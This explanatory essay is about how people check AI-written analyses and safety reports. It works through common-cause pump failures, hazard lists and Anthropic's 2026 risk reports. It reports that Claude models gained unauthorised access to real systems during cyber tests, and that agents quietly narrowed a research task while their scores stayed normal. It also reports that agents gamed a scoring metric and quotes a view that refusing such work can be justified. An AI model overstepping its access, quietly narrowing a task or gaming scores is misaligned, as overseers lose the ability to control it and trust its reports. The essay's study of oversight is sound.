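Less evidence exists on how often people use another AI to check an AI's output. Kelley and colleagues report that "a few" respondents compared several AI tools. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the practice among British business leaders, citing a survey by the market research company GWI. In that survey, 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. Checking with a second model catches fewer errors than it seems to, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

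Senior readers may also be less sceptical. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports an August survey by Charter, a research and media company, of 5,002 American office workers who use AI. About 33% of executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16% of staff who manage nobody. The survey measured only stated trust, so it does not show that executives check AI's work less.

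### Reading, recomputing and redoing

A person can check an analysis by reading the report, recomputing its figures from the same data and formulas, or redoing the analysis from the original question and sources. The table applies these three checks to errors in the clinic's cost estimate and the freezer study.

| Error | Reading | Recomputing | Redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | If the report shows the working | Yes | Yes |
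| Wrong conversion from watts | If the reader knows the rule | Not if the checker reuses the formula | Yes, unless the second analyst repeats it |
| Misread input | No | No | Yes |
| Figure from an earlier run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff training left out | If the reader thinks of it | No | If the second analyst includes it |
| Wrong question | If the reader knows what the clinic wanted | No | If the second analyst asks the clinic |
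| Clinics recorded wastage wrongly | No | No | Only with new data |

Reading an analysis takes the least work and can reveal some errors that recomputing its results cannot, such as an answer to the wrong question. Which errors readers find depends on what they know and think to check. A program can recompute the results in seconds if the code and data are available, but this does not reveal a bad choice of method. Redoing the analysis finds the most errors and takes far more work. The 164 human teams in the finance study spent an average of about two person-months each. An AI agent can redo an analysis for a few dollars, but if the same model did the original, the agent will probably make many of the same choices.

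Checking individual facts against the source takes much less time than redoing everything. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, readers took about 20 seconds longer per answer when they used the article than when they used the AI explanation. For a report with 100 such facts, using the article would take 34 more minutes, and readers would accept 26% of the wrong ones instead of 60%.

When readers can't check every figure, it matters which ones they check. If 5 of a report's 100 figures are wrong, a random sample of 10 has a 42% chance of including at least one of them. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested a better way to choose, using artificial scientific data in which 15% of the records contained errors. A program ranked the records by how suspicious they looked, and reviewing the top 10% found 64% of the errors, compared with 10% for a random selection.

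One of the program's tests recomputed values from other quantities in the same record. It almost never raised a false alarm, but it caught only 33% of all errors, mainly because many records lacked the quantities it needed. Most of the errors that all of the program's tests missed were wrong values that looked plausible.

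## AI-written safety analyses

A safety analysis is an argument that a machine, a factory or an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm. Regulators use these analyses to decide whether to license a reactor, for example, and engineers use them to choose safeguards. Language models now draft some of these documents, and AI developers use models to help assess the risks of their own systems.

A safety analysis is harder to check than the freezer study because its conclusion depends on a complete list of everything that could go wrong. If the analyst leaves something out, every sentence in the document can still be true. Readers notice missing material less often than wrong statements, as Virk and Liu found with business analyses. Omissions also take a long time to show up in practice. A bad sales forecast fails within months, but a plant with ten times the accident risk stated in its analysis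 may run for decades without an accident.

### Two backup pumps

Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, either of which can cool it alone. Each pump fails once in 100 demands. A model calculates the chance that both fail as 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

That multiplication assumes that the pumps fail independently. In practice, they may share a power supply, stand in the same room when it floods, or depend on a worker who left both valves closed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Let q be the chance that a pump fails and β the share of its failures that come from a cause that disables every pump at once. Then:

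P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is approximately the chance that both pumps fail separately on the same demand. If β is 10%, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two pumps fail together | Three pumps fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
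| 5% | 1 in 1,694 | 1 in 1,997 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 20% | 1 in 484 | 1 in 500 |

A third pump makes the system 100 times as reliable if failures are independent, but makes almost no difference if 10% of failures have a common cause. An analysis that assumes independence can therefore lead the plant's operators to buy another pump instead of a separate power supply.

Recomputing the result does not reveal the mistake of assuming that the two pumps fail independently, because 0.01 × 0.01 is 0.0001. A second model may make the same assumption, since models tend to share errors. Testing the pumps one at a time doesn't reveal it either, because each will fail about once in 100 demands whether or not they share a cause of failure.

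An engineer could find the problem in an afternoon by tracing the power cables, but finding it from the plant's own record would take far longer. If the plant needs its backup pumps once a month, it has a 98.8% chance of going ten years without a double failure if the pumps fail independently, and an 88% chance if 10% of failures have a common cause. Ten years without a double failure would therefore be almost no evidence for the lower estimate. To show with 95% confidence that double failures happen in no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, the plant would need about 30,000 demands without one, which would take 2,500 years.

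A very low estimate of risk also has to allow for the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that it has missed something important, in which case the true figure would be 1 in 1,000. For that reader, the overall risk is:

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/91,000

About nine tenths of this risk comes from the possibility of an omission, so halving the chance of an omission would nearly halve the risk, while more precise arithmetic would hardly lower it. Few experiments with AI-written analyses have found error rates as low as 1%, so a model's estimate of 1 in a million deserves little weight without other evidence.

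### Hazard lists

Engineers use structured methods so that they miss fewer hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through each part of a plant and asks what would happen if, for example, there were no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. Engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes its steps, which go from losses to hazards, then unsafe control actions, then safety constraints. For the pumps, the loss might be a damaged plant and the hazard a lack of cooling. One unsafe control action would be a controller failing to start a backup pump, and the constraint would require it to start one within a set time.

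A model can answer hundreds of such questions in minutes, and its general knowledge of past accidents will suggest many plausible hazards. But it can find a shared power cable only if someone gives it the right drawing. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper about AI assistance in safety engineering, cites studies that tested models on hazard analysis, HAZOP and product risk assessment. It also cites older research on how people become complacent when they rely on automation.

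Comparing a model's list with an expert's is difficult because the expert may have missed hazards too. In a hypothetical example, experts list 20 hazards, all real. A model lists 30, of which 24 are real and 6 are mistakes. The lists have 16 hazards in common. A tester who treats the experts' list as complete would count 14 false alarms, but 8 of these are real hazards that the experts missed. An engineer can review the model's list and remove the 6 mistakes, but that review would not cover hazards missing from both lists.

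The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. The model found 16 of the experts' 20 hazards, or 80%. If the lists are independent, the model's 24 real hazards should also be about 80% of the total, which makes the total 30. The lists contain 28 real hazards between them, so about two are missing. But the estimate would be the same if there were ten more hazards that neither the experts nor the model would ever think of, because the lists would not change. The estimate is too low whenever people and models tend to miss the same hazards. Comparing repeated runs of one model has the same weakness.

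The software around a model can introduce further errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis. It covers the model, the programs that validate and vote on its output, the step that releases the report, and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call, a report released with unresolved validation errors, and two documents wrongly attributed to different versions of the model. Each hazard leads to a constraint on the tool, such as a rule against releasing a report with unresolved errors. These constraints make the work easier to trace and check, but they do not ensure that the model has identified every hazard in the plant.

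Many workplaces appear to use AI-written safety documents without much review. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) describes a survey sponsored by Tradesafe, which sells workplace safety products. In the survey, 36% of workers said they had come across AI-generated safety documents with problems such as missing steps, outdated requirements or incorrect information, and 20% said they had seen an adverse outcome associated with an error in one. Only 23% of safety professionals said such documents got an independent review before use, and 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who was accountable for errors.

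The reported results include no comparison with documents written by people, so these figures do not show that AI makes safety documents worse. Workers may also not know whether a person or an AI wrote a document, and they can report only the missing steps they noticed.

### What an AI developer's risk report left out

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its models do some of the work on these reports, including searching records, running experiments and reviewing drafts. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment here means a model acting in ways its developer would consider unethical or clearly objectionable.

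As part of its argument, the August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and gives reasons why each is unlikely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the list useful but doubts that it can support a conclusion about dangers not on it. The company had prepared for these eight in particular, so they are a poor guide to how it would cope with something unexpected. A factory's hazard list has the same weakness, but engineers can draw on a long record of accidents in similar factories.

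In its previous report, from February, Anthropic missed an existing problem. Filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in the February report.

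The cause was a single setting that had turned off both the filters and the log of anything they flagged, so the log could not show that the filters were off. Anthropic reviewed the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it now rates the risk in February as low instead of very low, and says the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Outside reviewers can also find problems in such reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its updated review. When the August report came out, the trust that can order an outside review of it had not done so.

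### A search that missed an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic later published a review that corrected its count and explanation of the incidents.

The original count came from an AI-run search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The company chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate, it found a set the search had missed, from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. This set seems not to have been among the 141,000 transcripts, in which case rereading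 them would not have revealed the incident.

All the incidents took months to come to light. Before the fourth became public, the office of US Rep. Casar noted in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test a search well. A search with a 70% chance of finding each incident would find all four 24% of the time. The four may also have been easier to find than others, since the company already knew what they looked like.

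The company also withdrew its explanation. In July it had said the models seemed to have acted as they did because they believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' chains of thought, where they repeatedly said so. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

To test the explanation, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. If Claude Mythos 5 had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger evidence that the systems were real should have changed its behaviour. Stronger evidence made no meaningful difference until it was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model tool outputs from the incident without the preceding text. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real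 system than the model had been during the incident.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. This explanation has better support because it draws on experiments as well as what the models wrote. However, the company could not find a single root cause in training. Reasoning can also sway a model that is reviewing it.

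### Normal scores on a narrower task

A score may not show that the task itself has changed. The August risk report describes such a case, and *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on that report, recounts it in detail. Anthropic had several Claude agents look for training data that appears harmless but makes a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook, and a program scored the datasets they produced. Researchers followed the project mainly through the scores, the datasets and summaries.

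One agent noted a concern that the work amounted to getting around safety checks. It decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents then did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, read the notebook and found out what had happened.

This was a specification error, and the program missed it because it scored the datasets without checking whether the agents were still looking for new techniques. If the company had used the number of techniques found to estimate how many such dangers existed, the narrower search would have lowered the estimate, and the scores would not have shown the problem.

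Mowshowitz sees the case as a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, rather than of alignment. On this view, an agent may have good reason to refuse such a task, and it should be free to do so openly. The researchers were lucky that the agents recorded the decision where a person could read it.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents have also produced strong results in safety research when they had a clear goal. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

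PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after the weak teacher has trained it, and the best possible score is what the strong model would achieve if trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 65% and the best possible score is 80%, the PGR is 0.25.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, at a total cost of about $18,000. The comparison does not measure the relative skill of people and models, because the copies spent many more hours on the problem and could try methods beyond the original four.

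The agents' best method also worked on problems they had not used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, scores rose by only half a point, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea at this scale and used a simple scoring method, so a better attempt might succeed.

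Some agents raised their scores without solving the intended problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe several ways in which they did this:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off which ones worked.
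- Agents trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best.
- Agents changed one answer at a time and used the change in the score to work out which answer was correct.

The researchers disqualified the entries in which they detected such tricks. They had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting how often agents could submit results helped only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

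Researchers often test a method on problems from a different source, assuming that a shortcut will stop working there. This precaution also failed, because some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on those problems too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. The best method's results on mathematics and coding are good evidence that its high score did not come only from shortcuts, though they do not rule out undetected ones.

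Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. A claim that a system will not cause a rare disaster has no such score, because nobody can count the disasters a safeguard will fail to prevent before they happen.

In August, Anthropic reported a second project, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours and brought Opus 4.8's alignment scores close to those of the company's production models. The project is closer to practical safety work, but its result still depends on what the alignment tests measure. The company's pre-release tests had not indicated that Claude Mythos 5 could be as badly misaligned as it was in the July incidents.

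### Coverage, speed and human mistakes

Models can examine far more material than people can. After Anthropic discovered the gap in its filters, it had Claude Sonnet 5 scan what contractors had written during the affected months. Reading all 133 million exchanges at one minute each would have taken people about 1,100 working years. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards, and staff read those 62.

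Reading the flagged transcripts shows how many were false alarms but not how many dangerous ones the model missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would be unlikely to help. If one in a million were dangerous, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly inserting known examples to test whether a safeguard catches them, and the same method could test a search. But known examples may be easier to find than real ones, just as planted errors were easier to find in the experiments on reasoning.

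AI review is fast enough to use on documents that might otherwise get no second look. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the August draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and made three criticisms. One section was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly. The company had removed all details of an incident it could have described in general terms.

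This is evidence that a model can find omissions in a report when it has the underlying records. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, given more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail, but it published the report anyway. A fast review is of limited use if nobody has time to act on it. The reviewer was a Claude model judging an assessment of Claude models, a conflict disclosed at the start of the review. Its three criticisms also do not show how much it overlooked.

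People make mistakes in safety work too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults in training tasks as false alarms after an automated system had flagged them, so the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Part of the problem was that the company was creating tasks faster than it could check them. Requiring reviewers to give a reason for dismissing each warning might have prevented these mistakes, but always giving a person the final say would not have.

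A model's warning is usually easier to check than its assurance that a design is safe. An engineer can check a warning that two pumps may share a power cable by inspecting the wiring, and a false alarm wastes an hour. If the model finds no problem, the engineer has nothing specific to examine. Suppose a design has a 20% chance of containing a serious hazard nobody has noticed, and a review would find such a hazard half the time. If the review finds nothing, the chance falls only to 11%.
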